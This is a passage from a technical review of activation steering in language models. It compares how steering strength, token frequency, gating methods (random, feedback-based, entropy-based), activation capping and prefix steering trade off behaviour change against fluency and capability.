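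Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, scaled their vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between, say, honest and dishonest responses. This makes the coefficient easier to interpret, but a value that works at one layer may not work at another. On Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, steering towards compassion with a fixed coefficient worked best at layer 29, and high coefficients severely damaged coherence beyond layer 30.

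### Angle and length

The same α can also affect two tokens in the same response differently. Suppose v has length 1 and two activations lie at right angles to it, one of length 10 and the other of length 20. Adding 10v turns the shorter one by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer, but turns the longer one by only 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer. An activation of the same length that already points partly along v turns less.

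*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) therefore replaces α with two settings. The first is the angle between the steered activation and v, specified by its cosine. The second is the steered activation's length relative to its length before steering.

To find out whether the direction or the length of an activation carries the concept, researchers trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than guessing. The researchers then held the steering angle fixed and changed the length. At the strongest angle tested, a cosine of 0.7, making the steered activations 20% longer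 than the originals cut perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the steered behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

So the angle mostly determines the behaviour, and the length affects how well the model works after a large turn. A developer can't work out either from α alone. Several earlier methods keep the length constant to protect quality, but these results suggest that this can do harm at high strengths. The evidence for a particular length is weaker, because 1.2 was the largest factor tested and all the steering was at a single depth. Length also mattered less in ordinary steering. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed αv and then shrank each activation back to its original length, the results were very similar to those without shrinking.

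Specifying an angle removes one reason why α varies between tokens. The same angle may still give different behaviour rates on different models, because the later layers that turn the steered activation into text differ between models.

### Predicting the strength that a case needs

The variation in α between cases would matter much less if a developer could compute the necessary value from the model's internals. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible in *Look Before You Steer*, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each with a direction that can serve as a steering vector. For each of several hundred features related to refusal, the researchers raised the coefficient in steps from 0.25 to 20 until the model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts rose by at least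 10 percentage points.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features reached that threshold, at coefficients ranging from 2 to 10. At layer 22, 73 of 100 reached it. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, 73 of 75 features reached it at layer 20, but only 54 of 100 did at layer 36. The smallest useful coefficient therefore varied fivefold among features at layer 20 of the 2B model, and for some features it was larger than any tested.

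The geometry of the features partly predicted this. A push along one direction also moves the activation along similar directions, so a feature with many close neighbours should need a smaller push if those neighbours promote the same behaviour. Features in crowded regions did tend to need smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model, −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2B model and −0.22 at layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B. But crowding predicted almost none of the variation in the size of the coefficient. This may be partly because the search used coarse steps, since Khan and colleagues tested nothing between 5 and 10 or between 10 and 20. For now, a developer could use the geometry to decide which feature to try first, but not to choose its α.

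Other predictors have had mixed success. Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between how clearly the examples used to make a vector differ and how well the vector works (a correlation of −0.05). Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, had better results with a measure that applies the model's final read-out step to the activations of earlier layers. Across 24 pairs of concepts on five models, its rank correlation with steering effectiveness was between 0.86 and 0.91, and it also helped to choose the layer. The measure is useful before a search for α begins, but it predicts only whether steering will work, not the coefficient at which it will start or stop working.

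Some prompts respond strongly to a steering vector, while others don't respond or move the wrong way, according to experiments reviewed in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. Each prompt has an ideal direction, which runs from the model's current activation to one that would fluently express the target concept. A general-purpose steering vector points partly along that direction and partly sideways. The sideways part may push towards the target concept, which then appears at a low strength, or towards competing concepts, in which case the target appears only at a higher strength.

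In a test of this idea, shrinking the sideways part step by step raised both the strength at which the concept appeared and the strength up to which the text stayed valid. Removing the sideways part therefore made steering more stable but required a larger coefficient.

Gao and colleagues also recorded each prompt's critical strength, the α at which the concept first appeared. On Gemma 2B, prompts with similar ideal directions did not tend to have similar critical strengths (the correlation was −0.034), as they should if the ideal direction determined the critical strength. The researchers also argue mathematically that the ideal direction can't reliably predict critical strength, because a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can produce the same ideal direction and respond differently to the same steering. This rules out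 a forecast from the two directions alone, though a predictor with access to more of the model's state might do better. Until there is one, a developer who uses a single α for all prompts will steer some too little and others too much.

### Feedback control

Engineers often deal with an unpredictable system by measuring the error and correcting it as they go. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply the standard industrial method, PID control, to steering. The error r(k) at layer k is the difference between the average activation on prompts that show the wanted behaviour and the average on prompts that show the unwanted one. The steering vector at that layer is then

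u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·[r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + Kd·[r(k) − r(k − 1)]

The three constants, called gains, set the weight of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. Ordinary steering uses only the proportional term, which pushes in proportion to the current error. This can leave some error uncorrected. For example, a car with simple cruise control settles slightly below the chosen speed on a hill, because the controller needs some remaining error to produce extra power. In a transformer, each layer's own computation can have the same effect as the hill. The integral term adds up past errors, so the correction keeps growing until the error is gone. It can overshoot, and the derivative term damps the overshoot by reacting to how fast the error is changing.

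Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term removes the part of the lasting error that steering can counteract, provided the gains are small enough and the layers don't amplify errors too much. On 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, their method cut the toxicity of Gemma 2 2B from 4.17% to 0.51%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 5.80% to 0.72%. The best version with only the proportional term reached 0.68% and 1.21%, and its differences from the full method are no larger than the reported spread between runs. Most of the reduction came from the proportional term, which alone reached 1.12% and 1.78% even when the researchers computed each layer's vector without allowing for the steering at earlier layers. Gemma's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 13.98 to 15.22.

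The evidence for better predictability comes from sweeps of the gains. Two Gemma models with different tasks responded similarly. Most of the benefit came as Ki rose to between 0.05 and 0.10, and a small Kd prevented the instability that a large Ki could cause. A developer might therefore be able to reuse the gains where α would need a new search, though two models from one family are limited evidence for this.

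The feedback also runs from layer to layer, using activations averaged over a fixed set of training prompts, not the model's behaviour. It finishes before deployment and produces a fixed vector for each layer, so nothing detects when a particular answer starts to turn toxic or raises the strength in response. The guarantee applies to the average activation, and a developer still has to measure how that translates into a behaviour rate.

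The token-level methods of Herbster and colleagues come closer to feedback on the actual text. They measure how far each token's activation lies along v, leave it alone if it is already on the honest side of a boundary, and otherwise move it to a target or mirror it across the boundary. The strength can therefore be small when a token needs only a small correction. All the methods substantially restored honesty and compassion under a malicious system prompt, but a fixed α damaged general abilities the most and caused much more repetition in long conversations. Because the token-level methods also decide which tokens to steer, some of their advantage over a fixed α may come from frequency rather than from a better choice of strength.

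### Measuring the usable range

In practice, researchers search for α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, then looking below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) sets its range of strengths similarly, extending it on each side until the one or two largest strengths produce incoherent text or broken images.

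*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds the α that gives a chosen level of coherence by binary search, repeatedly halving a range that starts as 0 to 10. About ten halvings narrow the range to 0.01. The search works only if coherence falls steadily as α grows, a pattern that Bas and Novak's reported averages support. It wouldn't work for the trait score, because that rises and then falls.

A search for a suitable steering strength can require few answers. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers, then steps of 0.1 around the best one, with five questions at each setting, for at most 105 answers per vector. It selected the setting with the strongest trait among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. Five questions are enough to find the strength above which typical answers lose coherence,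 but not enough to set a safe limit. If one answer in ten breaks down at some strength, there is a 59% chance that all five will look fine. The maximum also depends on the coherence standard. Herbster and colleagues required 90% of the coherence of the unsteered, well-behaved model, which could give a different maximum for the same vector.

Within the measured range, α controls the average fairly smoothly. The behaviour usually increases with α, slowly at first and then quickly. For sentiment in summaries, the quick increase came close to the upper edge of the range. Outside the range, raising α can reduce the behaviour, which fails the test for smoothness.

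Developers can predict the effect of a steering strength well if it falls between strengths they have already tried, as the close fit that Bigelow and colleagues obtained on Llama-3.1-8B suggests, but they predict poorly for cases nobody has measured. The usable range differs between features at one layer and between prompts for one vector, and for toxicity in summaries there was hardly any range. Rescaling the coefficient shortens the search for this range but doesn't replace it. A developer who changes the vector, the layer, the model or the kind of prompt has to measure both ends of the range again.

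## The share of tokens steered

A developer who has found a usable α can keep it fixed and vary the share of tokens steered. For some behaviours, steering half of the tokens at random keeps nearly all of the effect of dense steering, while for others it keeps less than half. The effect depends on which tokens the gate selects as well as on the frequency p.

### Flipping a coin at each token

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi and colleagues built each steering vector with a sparse autoencoder. They picked the ten features that were most active on text showing the target behaviour compared with neutral text, added up their directions and scaled the sum to length 1. They then raised α under dense steering until just before the text became much less fluent, which gave 2 to 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 to 35 for Gemma 2 2B. They kept these values when they lowered p, although they found that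 a lower p works best with a higher α.

At every token, the program draws a new random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below p, the program adds αv to the residual stream at one middle layer; otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. In the block version, the program draws only once per response, to decide whether to steer the first 32 or 64 tokens.

One task was to make continuations of 300 highly toxic prompts less toxic. The others were to make continuations of neutral half-sentences express fear or sadness. Each continuation was at most 128 tokens long, and separate classifiers estimated the probability that it was toxic, fearful or sad. The table shows the average change in that probability on Gemma, compared with no steering, when the program chose at random whether to steer each token.

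| p | Realised ratio | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.706 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

The reduction in toxicity rises early and then flattens. At p = 0.1 it is already 46% of its value at p = 0.9, and at p = 0.5 it is 90%. For fear, the corresponding figures are 5% and 43%, and the curve gets steeper towards the end. Steering toxicity in Llama also took fewer steered tokens than steering emotions. Steering half of the tokens gave over 95% of the dense reduction in toxicity, while fear and sadness passed 75% of the dense gain only by p = 0.7.

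The toy model in which one steered token can be enough to change the outcome fits the toxicity figures well. When scaled to match the top and bottom rows of the table, it predicts reductions of 0.214, 0.249 and 0.261 for the three rows between them, all within the reported spread of the measurements. The same formula can't fit the fear figures, because its curve can only flatten as p rises.

With the block gate at p = 0.9, widening the window from 32 to 64 tokens barely changed the reduction in toxicity (0.230 and 0.232) but nearly doubled the gain in fear, from 0.070 to 0.135. The reduction in toxicity also barely changed at the other values of p tested. Steering may therefore prevent toxicity mostly within the first 32 tokens, perhaps because a continuation that starts politely tends to stay polite, while fear may build up over the whole text. The reduction in toxicity could also level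 off because the probability of toxicity can't fall below zero.

Both curves rise at every step, unlike many of the dose-response curves for α, which turn down at high strengths. This is partly because p has a maximum of 1, where every token is steered. The developer has already checked that the text stays fluent at that maximum with the chosen α, but raising α can lead to strengths that nobody has tried.

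Perplexity and repetition also rose with p on Gemma's toxicity task, and both were high under dense steering. A developer who needs only part of the effect can therefore steer fewer tokens and keep the text more fluent. For toxicity, steering half of the tokens gives 90% of the effect available at p = 0.9, so the developer loses little of the effect by doing this.

These results come from steering with three safeguards. After each push, the program restored the activation to its original length and kept its component along v between 0 and 40. It also penalised repeated words. In one test on Gemma, the safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30, so the effect of p might be much less orderly without them.

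The safeguards also mean that α isn't always the size of the push. In the toxicity runs of *Right Token, Right Time*, for example, Gemma's v points towards toxic text and α is −35. A token whose component along v starts at 10 would move by only 10 instead of 35, because the lower limit is 0. Two tokens with open gates can therefore receive quite different pushes from the same α.

### Set and realised ratios

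Block steering at p = 0.9 with a 32-token window steered only 27% of the tokens. The gate opened for about nine responses in ten, but steering covered only the first 32 tokens of each. If every response had been 128 tokens long, the share would have been about 22.5%, so some responses were probably shorter. At the same setting, the average share would be 90% for 32-token responses and under 6% for 500-token responses.

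Matching the realised ratio doesn't make gates equivalent, however. Three of the settings that Eshraghi and colleagues tested on Gemma steered nearly the same share of tokens:

| Gate | p | Tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flip per token | 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| One flip per response, 64-token window | 0.5 | 26% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| One flip per response, 32-token window | 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |

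The reduction in toxicity varies by a factor of two. For block steering, it follows the share of responses that receive any steering, which is 50% in the second row and 90% in the third. This is close to the linear relationship the theory predicts for gating whole responses. The settings rank differently on fear, although the reported spreads overlap. A record that a developer "steered 27% of tokens" would therefore be accurate for both block settings but would not distinguish them.

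Even the simple coin flip steered slightly fewer tokens than intended, with a realised ratio of 0.869 at p = 0.9. If that figure covers all 300 toxicity responses, chance can't explain the gap, because random draws at p = 0.9 over 30,000 tokens would give a ratio between 0.897 and 0.903 in 95% of runs.

The later experiments in *Right Token, Right Time* raise the same puzzle. Across six combinations of model and task, the random gate's realised ratio ranged from 0.48 to 0.53 at p = 0.5 and from 0.86 to 0.94 at p = 0.9. Eshraghi and colleagues attribute the spread to the random draws, but a coin flip varies most at p = 0.5, so chance alone should have produced a narrower range at p = 0.9. The errors are small, but they are another reason to log which gates opened.

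### Choosing the tokens that need it

A random gate needlessly steers some tokens that already fit the target. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues therefore compared gates that choose tokens differently but use the same vector, layer, α and target p.

Their simpler gate, contrastive feature projection (CFP), measures how far each activation already lies in the desired direction, using its component along v for a behaviour the developer wants to induce, or along −v for one to suppress. The gate opens if this component is at or below a threshold τ.

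The researchers chose τ by binary search on 100 held-out examples, stopping when the gate opened for the target share of tokens. They kept steering on during the search because steering one token improves the alignment of later tokens, which then need less steering. A threshold chosen without steering would open the gate too rarely once steering was on. After τ is fixed, CFP adds about a millionth of the model's computation per token.

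CFP has no memory, so it treats a brief dip in alignment in the same way as a long drift away from the target. The second gate, closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering (CLABS), takes account of recent tokens. It first converts the alignment into standard deviations above or below its usual value, written ŝ. At each token it then calculates

e_t = s* − ŝ_t

ē_t = (1 − λ)·ē_(t−1) + λ·e_t

p_t = p0 + Kp·e_t + Ki·ē_t, limited to between 0 and 1

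Here s* is the alignment the developer wants, e_t is the current shortfall, and ē_t is a running average of shortfalls in which recent tokens count most. The gate then opens with probability p_t. The bias p0 sets the overall frequency, and the researchers tune it on the held-out examples.

They set Kp to 1, Ki to 0.2, λ to 0.2 and s* to 0.75. If a token falls half a standard deviation further behind the target, its chance of being steered rises by about 50 percentage points at once. If the text stays that far behind, the running average, which covers roughly the last five tokens, adds almost another 10 points over the next several tokens.

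The CFP and CLABS gates had two to three times the effect of the random gate at the smallest budgets. CLABS recovered 89% to 92% of the dense effect on fear and sadness when it steered about half of the tokens. The gates' results converged as p rose because every gate is equivalent to dense steering at p = 1.

Removing parts of CLABS shows where the gain comes from. On Gemma's toxicity task at p = 0.5, with responses capped at 64 tokens, a gate with a constant probability reduced toxicity by 0.12. Adding only the running average raised the reduction to 0.15, adding only the current shortfall raised it to 0.21, and adding both raised it to 0.24. Most of the improvement came from using the current token's shortfall. The running average added another 0.03, not much more than the 0.02 variation between runs.

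The constant-probability gate in that test works like the coin flip in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. Both papers used Gemma 2 2B, p = 0.5 and an α of size 35 for toxicity, yet the reductions were 0.12 and 0.237. The experiments steered different parts of the layer and used different response lengths and prompts. A developer who copied only p and α from one paper could misjudge the effect by a factor of two.

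### The cost of each gate

The choice of tokens also affects fluency. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma away from toxicity while it answered 200 everyday requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The perplexity of its answers was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with dense steering (see table).

| Gate | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
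| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

Steering 80% of the tokens with CLABS apparently reduced fluency less than steering 50% at random. But the paper reports the share of tokens actually steered only for the toxicity and emotion tasks, not for these instructions. If CFP and CLABS kept the thresholds and biases tuned on toxicity data, they may have steered less often than intended, since most of the instructions were harmless and the answers were probably well aligned from the start. Some of their advantage could then come from steering fewer tokens.

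The share of tokens steered can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity still differed in the test on toxicity prompts, where the researchers matched the ratios. It was 8.4 without steering, 8.6 with CLABS and 9.8 with a constant probability.

Even a good gate can't stop some kinds of steering from making answers worse. A fearful answer to a practical question is less helpful, even if the text is fluent. When the researchers steered Gemma towards fear on the same instructions, GPT-5 mini, one of the two judging models, preferred CLABS's answers at p = 0.5 to the unsteered ones only 45% of the time, compared with 41% for the random gate.

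### How far the stability proof goes

A gate that responds to its own effects could overshoot, for instance by steering too many tokens, then too few, then too many again. To rule this out, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that alignment follows a simple linear rule:

ŝ_(t+1) = φ·ŝ_t + (1 − φ)·b + g·m_t + noise

The constant φ is the share of a token's alignment that carries over to the next one, b is the level to which unsteered text returns, and g is the boost from steering one token. The gate m_t is 1 or 0, as before. The researchers prove that CLABS is stable under this rule if

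0 ≤ φ − g·Kp < 1 and 0 ≤ g·Ki < (2 − λ)(1 + φ − g·Kp)/λ

With their settings, only the first condition matters, because the second holds whenever the first does. The first requires that g, the boost from one push, be no larger than φ, the share of alignment that carries over. The conditions guarantee stability, but a gate that fails them may still be stable. A developer has to estimate φ and g from the model before checking the conditions.

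Here, "stable" means that the average shortfall settles at a fixed value, not necessarily zero. Unlike the integral term in Nguyen and colleagues' controller, CLABS gives old errors less and less weight, so it can shrink the shortfall but not eliminate it. For a given p0, with φ = 0.5 and g = 0.4, the current-shortfall term cuts the lasting shortfall by 44% compared with a constant probability, and the running average cuts what remains by another 8%.

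The proof for the linear model applies only while p_t stays strictly between 0 and 1. With Kp = 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment is enough to move p_t across that whole range. If alignment were normally distributed with the calibrated spread, p_t would be at 0 or 1 for more than 60% of tokens, and the proof would not apply to them. Steering may narrow the spread, so the true share could be lower.

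In the model, every push also has the same effect, g. The long-run average alignment is b + g·p/(1 − φ), which depends on how many tokens the gate selects but not on which ones. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tokens matters only because some pushes have more effect than others. So although their proof can help a developer avoid unstable settings, the evidence that CLABS beats a random gate is entirely experimental.

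### Gates that open on unwanted content

CFP and CLABS set a target p and tune the gate to match it. Other gates apply a rule about which content needs steering, so the frequency depends on how often that content appears.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of this kind. Conditional activation steering (CAST) measures how closely the current activation matches a "condition" direction, such as one for toxic text, and applies the full push if the match passes a threshold. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) instead multiplies the push by a small classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1.

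DSAS blurs the distinction between frequency and magnitude. If the classifier outputs 0.5 at every token, the result is identical to dense steering with half the α. If it outputs 1 at half of the tokens and 0 at the rest, the average is the same, but the result is sparse steering at full strength. The average output therefore no longer measures the share of tokens steered, and a developer needs the whole distribution of outputs to know how often and how strongly the model was steered.

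Fereidouni and colleagues also choose which neurons to steer. A neuron here is one of the numbers that make up an activation. Their method leaves a neuron alone if its values don't clearly distinguish toxic from non-toxic examples, or if its current value is more typical of non-toxic text. This adds a second kind of frequency, the share of neurons steered at each token. This share affects magnitude, because leaving out neurons shortens the push. If all the entries of v were the same size, steering half the neurons would reduce the push to 71% of its full length.

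The researchers compared the methods on Gemma 3 4B at a similar loss of capability. For each method, they chose the α that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering the model's average probability of the correct answer on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, by no more than 3%. Without steering, 6.52% of continuations were toxic. CAST reduced this to 3.70%, DSAS to 3.52%, and DSAS with the neuron gates to 0.48%. The neuron gates helped less on Qwen 3 1.7B, where adding them to DSAS reduced the toxic share from 4.06% to 2.32%.

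Because each method had its own α, these figures don't isolate the effect of steering fewer tokens or neurons. A more selective gate does less damage at a given strength, so it may allow a larger α within the same limits. The comparison is still fair for a developer choosing between complete methods.

### Gates that open when the model is uncertain

A gate can also select tokens by the model's uncertainty about the next token. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 and three give 1.10.

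The method changes the output probabilities, not the activations. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, a second model, trained to predict how good the finished answer will be, scores the ten most likely next tokens, and the method raises the probabilities of those with high scores. When the entropy is below the threshold, the method leaves the original model's probabilities unchanged.

The best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Random gates did worse than entropy gates when steering a similar share of tokens. The advantage over dense steering was uneven. GPT-4o rated answers from Qwen3-4B on a ten-point scale, using 100 general instructions and 100 harmful requests. Sparse steering scored 7.69 on the general instructions, against 7.18 for dense steering, but 9.34 on the harmful requests, against 9.56. Sparse steering has a clearer benefit in speed, because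 scoring ten candidates at every token makes generation take roughly ten times as much compute.

The best entropy threshold was close to 1.0 across models and tasks, but the share of tokens that passed it varied. Harmful requests made the models more uncertain, so the gate opened more often on them than on general questions. As a result, p can change with the mix of requests even when the threshold is fixed. This is an advantage here because the requests that needed more steering received it without any adjustment.

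The gate also opened mostly near the start of responses to harmful requests, while on general instructions it opened more evenly throughout the response. This fits the block-steering results, in which steering the first 32 tokens reduced toxicity nearly as much as steering a 64-token window.

In Eshraghi and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, gates based on entropy had among the weakest effects at small budgets. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Eshraghi and colleagues borrowed only the entropy rule and used it to time a fixed push to the activations. They also used the entropy from the previous step, since the current value isn't available until after the steered layer. Hu and colleagues' method chooses between candidate tokens, so it can do the most when several are plausible, while a fixed push has no such link to uncertainty. The best tokens to steer may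 therefore depend on what the intervention does to them.

### Activation capping

Activation capping uses one threshold to decide both whether to steer a token and how hard. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, several of them from Anthropic, developed it in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual helpful character. They recorded a model's activations while it answered normally and while it played as many as 275 roles, such as a ghost or a trickster. The average difference between the normal and role-playing activations gives a direction v, the Assistant Axis.

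Capping sets a minimum, τ, for the component of each activation along this axis:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and ⟨h, v⟩ is its component along the unit vector v. The formula raises this component to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged.

Suppose three tokens have components of 8, 10 and 13. With τ = 11, the method steers two of them, by 3 and 1. With τ = 14, it steers all three, by 6, 4 and 1. Raising the threshold increased both the share of tokens steered and the push each receives. The developer can't change one without the other, and the size of both changes depends on where the text's activations lie.

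Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the components they recorded in normal and role-playing answers. They applied it at 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and at 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to get around safety training, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability.

The share of tokens that capping steers in use can differ from 25%, because the 25th percentile was calculated from the recorded answers, which contained far more role-play than most conversations do. The threshold was also close to the average for normal Assistant answers, so many ordinary tokens could fall slightly below it and receive a small push. Each capped layer has its own threshold, so capping can steer a token at some layers but not at others.

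The language of the conversation can change the frequency even more. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared Qwen3-32B's normal answers in 31 languages with thresholds calibrated in English. The average English activation was above the threshold, so capping would leave it unchanged, but the averages for all 30 other languages were below it. The cap would therefore intervene in ordinary, harmless answers in those languages.

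The cap would also push activations further in languages with less text on the web, because these languages tended to lie further below the threshold (a rank correlation of 0.83 between a language's share of web pages and its position on the axis). Yoo and colleagues measured average activations and did not run the capped model in each language, so the effect on the quality or safety of the answers is unknown. They suggest that developers may need to calibrate the threshold separately for each language.

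## Whether frequency can be traded for magnitude

Frequency and magnitude can partly replace each other. A developer who steers fewer tokens can recover some of the lost effect with a larger α, but how much larger depends on the model, the behaviour and the choice of tokens. It is still unclear whether steering some tokens strongly does less damage than steering all of them weakly for the same change in behaviour.

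### The best coefficient at each frequency

In one experiment on fear, Eshraghi and colleagues searched separately at each p for the α that raised the probability of fear most while the text stayed fluent. This best α rose as p fell, from 30 at p = 1 to 35 at p = 0.2 on Gemma 2 2B, and from 2.5 to 5 over the same range on Llama 3.1 8B.

The abstract of the paper's first version, from July 2026, states that the best α scales inversely with p. The revision claims only that α rises as p falls. The first claim is much stronger because it implies that the product pα is constant. Steering a fifth of the tokens would then take five times the coefficient needed to steer every token, or 150 on Gemma and 12.5 on Llama. The product instead fell from 30 to 7 on Gemma and from 2.5 to 1 on Llama.

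A constant product would make sense if only the total push mattered. That would require each push to have an effect proportional to α, and the effects on different tokens to add together. Frequency and magnitude would then be two ways of adjusting the same total.

Saturation rules this out, because once a push has made the target words almost certain at some token, a larger push there can add very little. As an invented example, suppose that each token triggers the behaviour independently, with a probability of 0.1% if unsteered and 5% if steered at α = 1, and that the log-odds rise linearly with α. The table gives the α needed to keep the behaviour rate at its dense level.

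| p | α needed | α if pα were constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.46 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 2.74 | 20 |

As p falls, α has to rise only slightly at first, because a small increase is enough to double a token's low chance of setting off the behaviour. The required α then rises steeply as that chance approaches 100%, and below p = 0.049 no α is large enough.

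The safeguards that Eshraghi and colleagues use also limit the effect of a larger α. Suppose an activation has length 10 and is at right angles to v. Pushing it by 10 along v and then rescaling it to its original length moves it by 7.7, while a push of 50 moves it by only 12.7. Five times the coefficient on a fifth of the tokens would therefore produce only a third of the average displacement, even before the cap on the component along v applies.

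Eshraghi and colleagues measured this displacement at the steered layer. Raising p displaced more positions, and raising α displaced each steered position further. They conclude that either can be used to produce the same behaviour, and that a modest increase in α can make up for a lower p. The displacement is weak evidence for this, because steering along a direction with no effect on behaviour would also displace the activations.

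The best values of α don't show how much extra magnitude makes up for a lower frequency either. The best α at p = 0.2 produces the largest effect possible at that frequency without losing fluency, but this may still be smaller than the effect of dense steering. On Gemma, steering 80% fewer tokens raised the best α by only 5 from the 30 chosen for dense steering. Perplexity under dense steering climbed sharply just above 30, so the small rise may mostly reflect how hard a single token can be pushed before the text suffers.

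### Steering only the opening

A developer can also lower the frequency by stopping the steering early. Zhu and Zhu (2026) do this in *One Token Can Be Enough* with prefix steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and covers a fixed number of consecutive positions. Their safety, sentiment and politeness tasks limit answers to 512 tokens. In an answer of that length, steering one position gives a p of about 0.2%.

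They tested it on OLMo 3 7B with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse, and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They defined strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer, and tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. For each number of steered positions, they chose the strength that gave the most control on a tuning set of 50 examples while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score.

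Steering only a short prefix kept most of the control gained by steering to the end of the answer, and it preserved more capability. In one example, the model was steered only at the last prompt token, and it opened with "Sorry" and refused a request for drug synthesis instructions. Steering at the start can be enough because each word of a refusal makes the next more likely.

That explanation works less well for another task, in which the model had to solve a mathematics problem and then state the answer in a set format. Steering only the first one or five positions still influenced the format of the final line, which came after all the reasoning. Zhu and Zhu suggest that steering may change a lasting internal state, or that the generated text may carry the effect forward, but they can't tell which from their experiments. Across four models and five tasks, steering only a short prefix often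 balanced control and capability better than full steering, although full steering gave stronger control in some cases.

They also varied the strength for prefixes of one and five tokens and for full steering. A higher strength partly made up for a shorter prefix. With full steering, a higher strength added little safety and greatly reduced capability.

Zhu and Zhu derive an exchange rate for a single attention head. Suppose that steering several positions at strength λ changes what the head passes on to a later token. To get nearly the same output by steering only one of those positions, the strength there has to be

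β* = λ × (attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to the one position)

If a later token attends equally to four steered positions, β* is 4λ, and the product of frequency and magnitude is again constant. For a position that receives half of the attention, β* is only 2λ, and for one that receives a tenth, it is 10λ. Attention differs between heads and changes with every new token, so no single β* works for a whole answer. The match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged.

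In a test on 100 HarmBench prompts, steering at the predicted strength β* reproduced the attention output of 128 positions steered at strength 0.1 better than the other strengths tested. However, β* was not used to choose the steering strength. Copying the output of full steering could also copy its damage, and repeated pushes change later activations in ways that the formula doesn't include.

### Which positions tolerate a large coefficient

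The limit on α also depends heavily on where the pushes are applied. Before their main experiments, Gao and colleagues tested four choices of position on two chat models to find the smallest coefficient at which most outputs became corrupted, meaning nonsensical or very repetitive.

| Steered positions | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens of the prompt | 5 | 5 |
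| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The models tolerated a coefficient 17 to 27 times larger at one token than at all tokens. But they tolerated the same large coefficient at every output token, so the number of steered tokens can't explain the difference. If the limit applied to the coefficient summed over the steered tokens, steering every token of a 32-token output, the maximum length, should have required a coefficient about 32 times smaller than steering one.

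The low limits appear only when the steering covers the whole prompt, probably because a strong push on every prompt token distorts how the model processes the question, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this. They estimated the limits only roughly, to set the range of later experiments, and a 32-token output may end before slower damage shows. Zhu and Zhu, however, found that steering throughout the answer lowered exam accuracy, which can fall long before the text turns into nonsense.

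A maximum α found for one set of positions may therefore be badly wrong for another. For Gemma, an α of 50 is near the limit for output tokens but ten times the limit for the prompt.

### The missing comparison

Sparse steering does less damage than dense steering at the same α, as expected, because it pushes less in total. A developer could also reduce damage by keeping every gate open and lowering α. To show that gating is better, a researcher would have to lower α under dense steering until both methods change the behaviour equally, and then compare fluency or capability.

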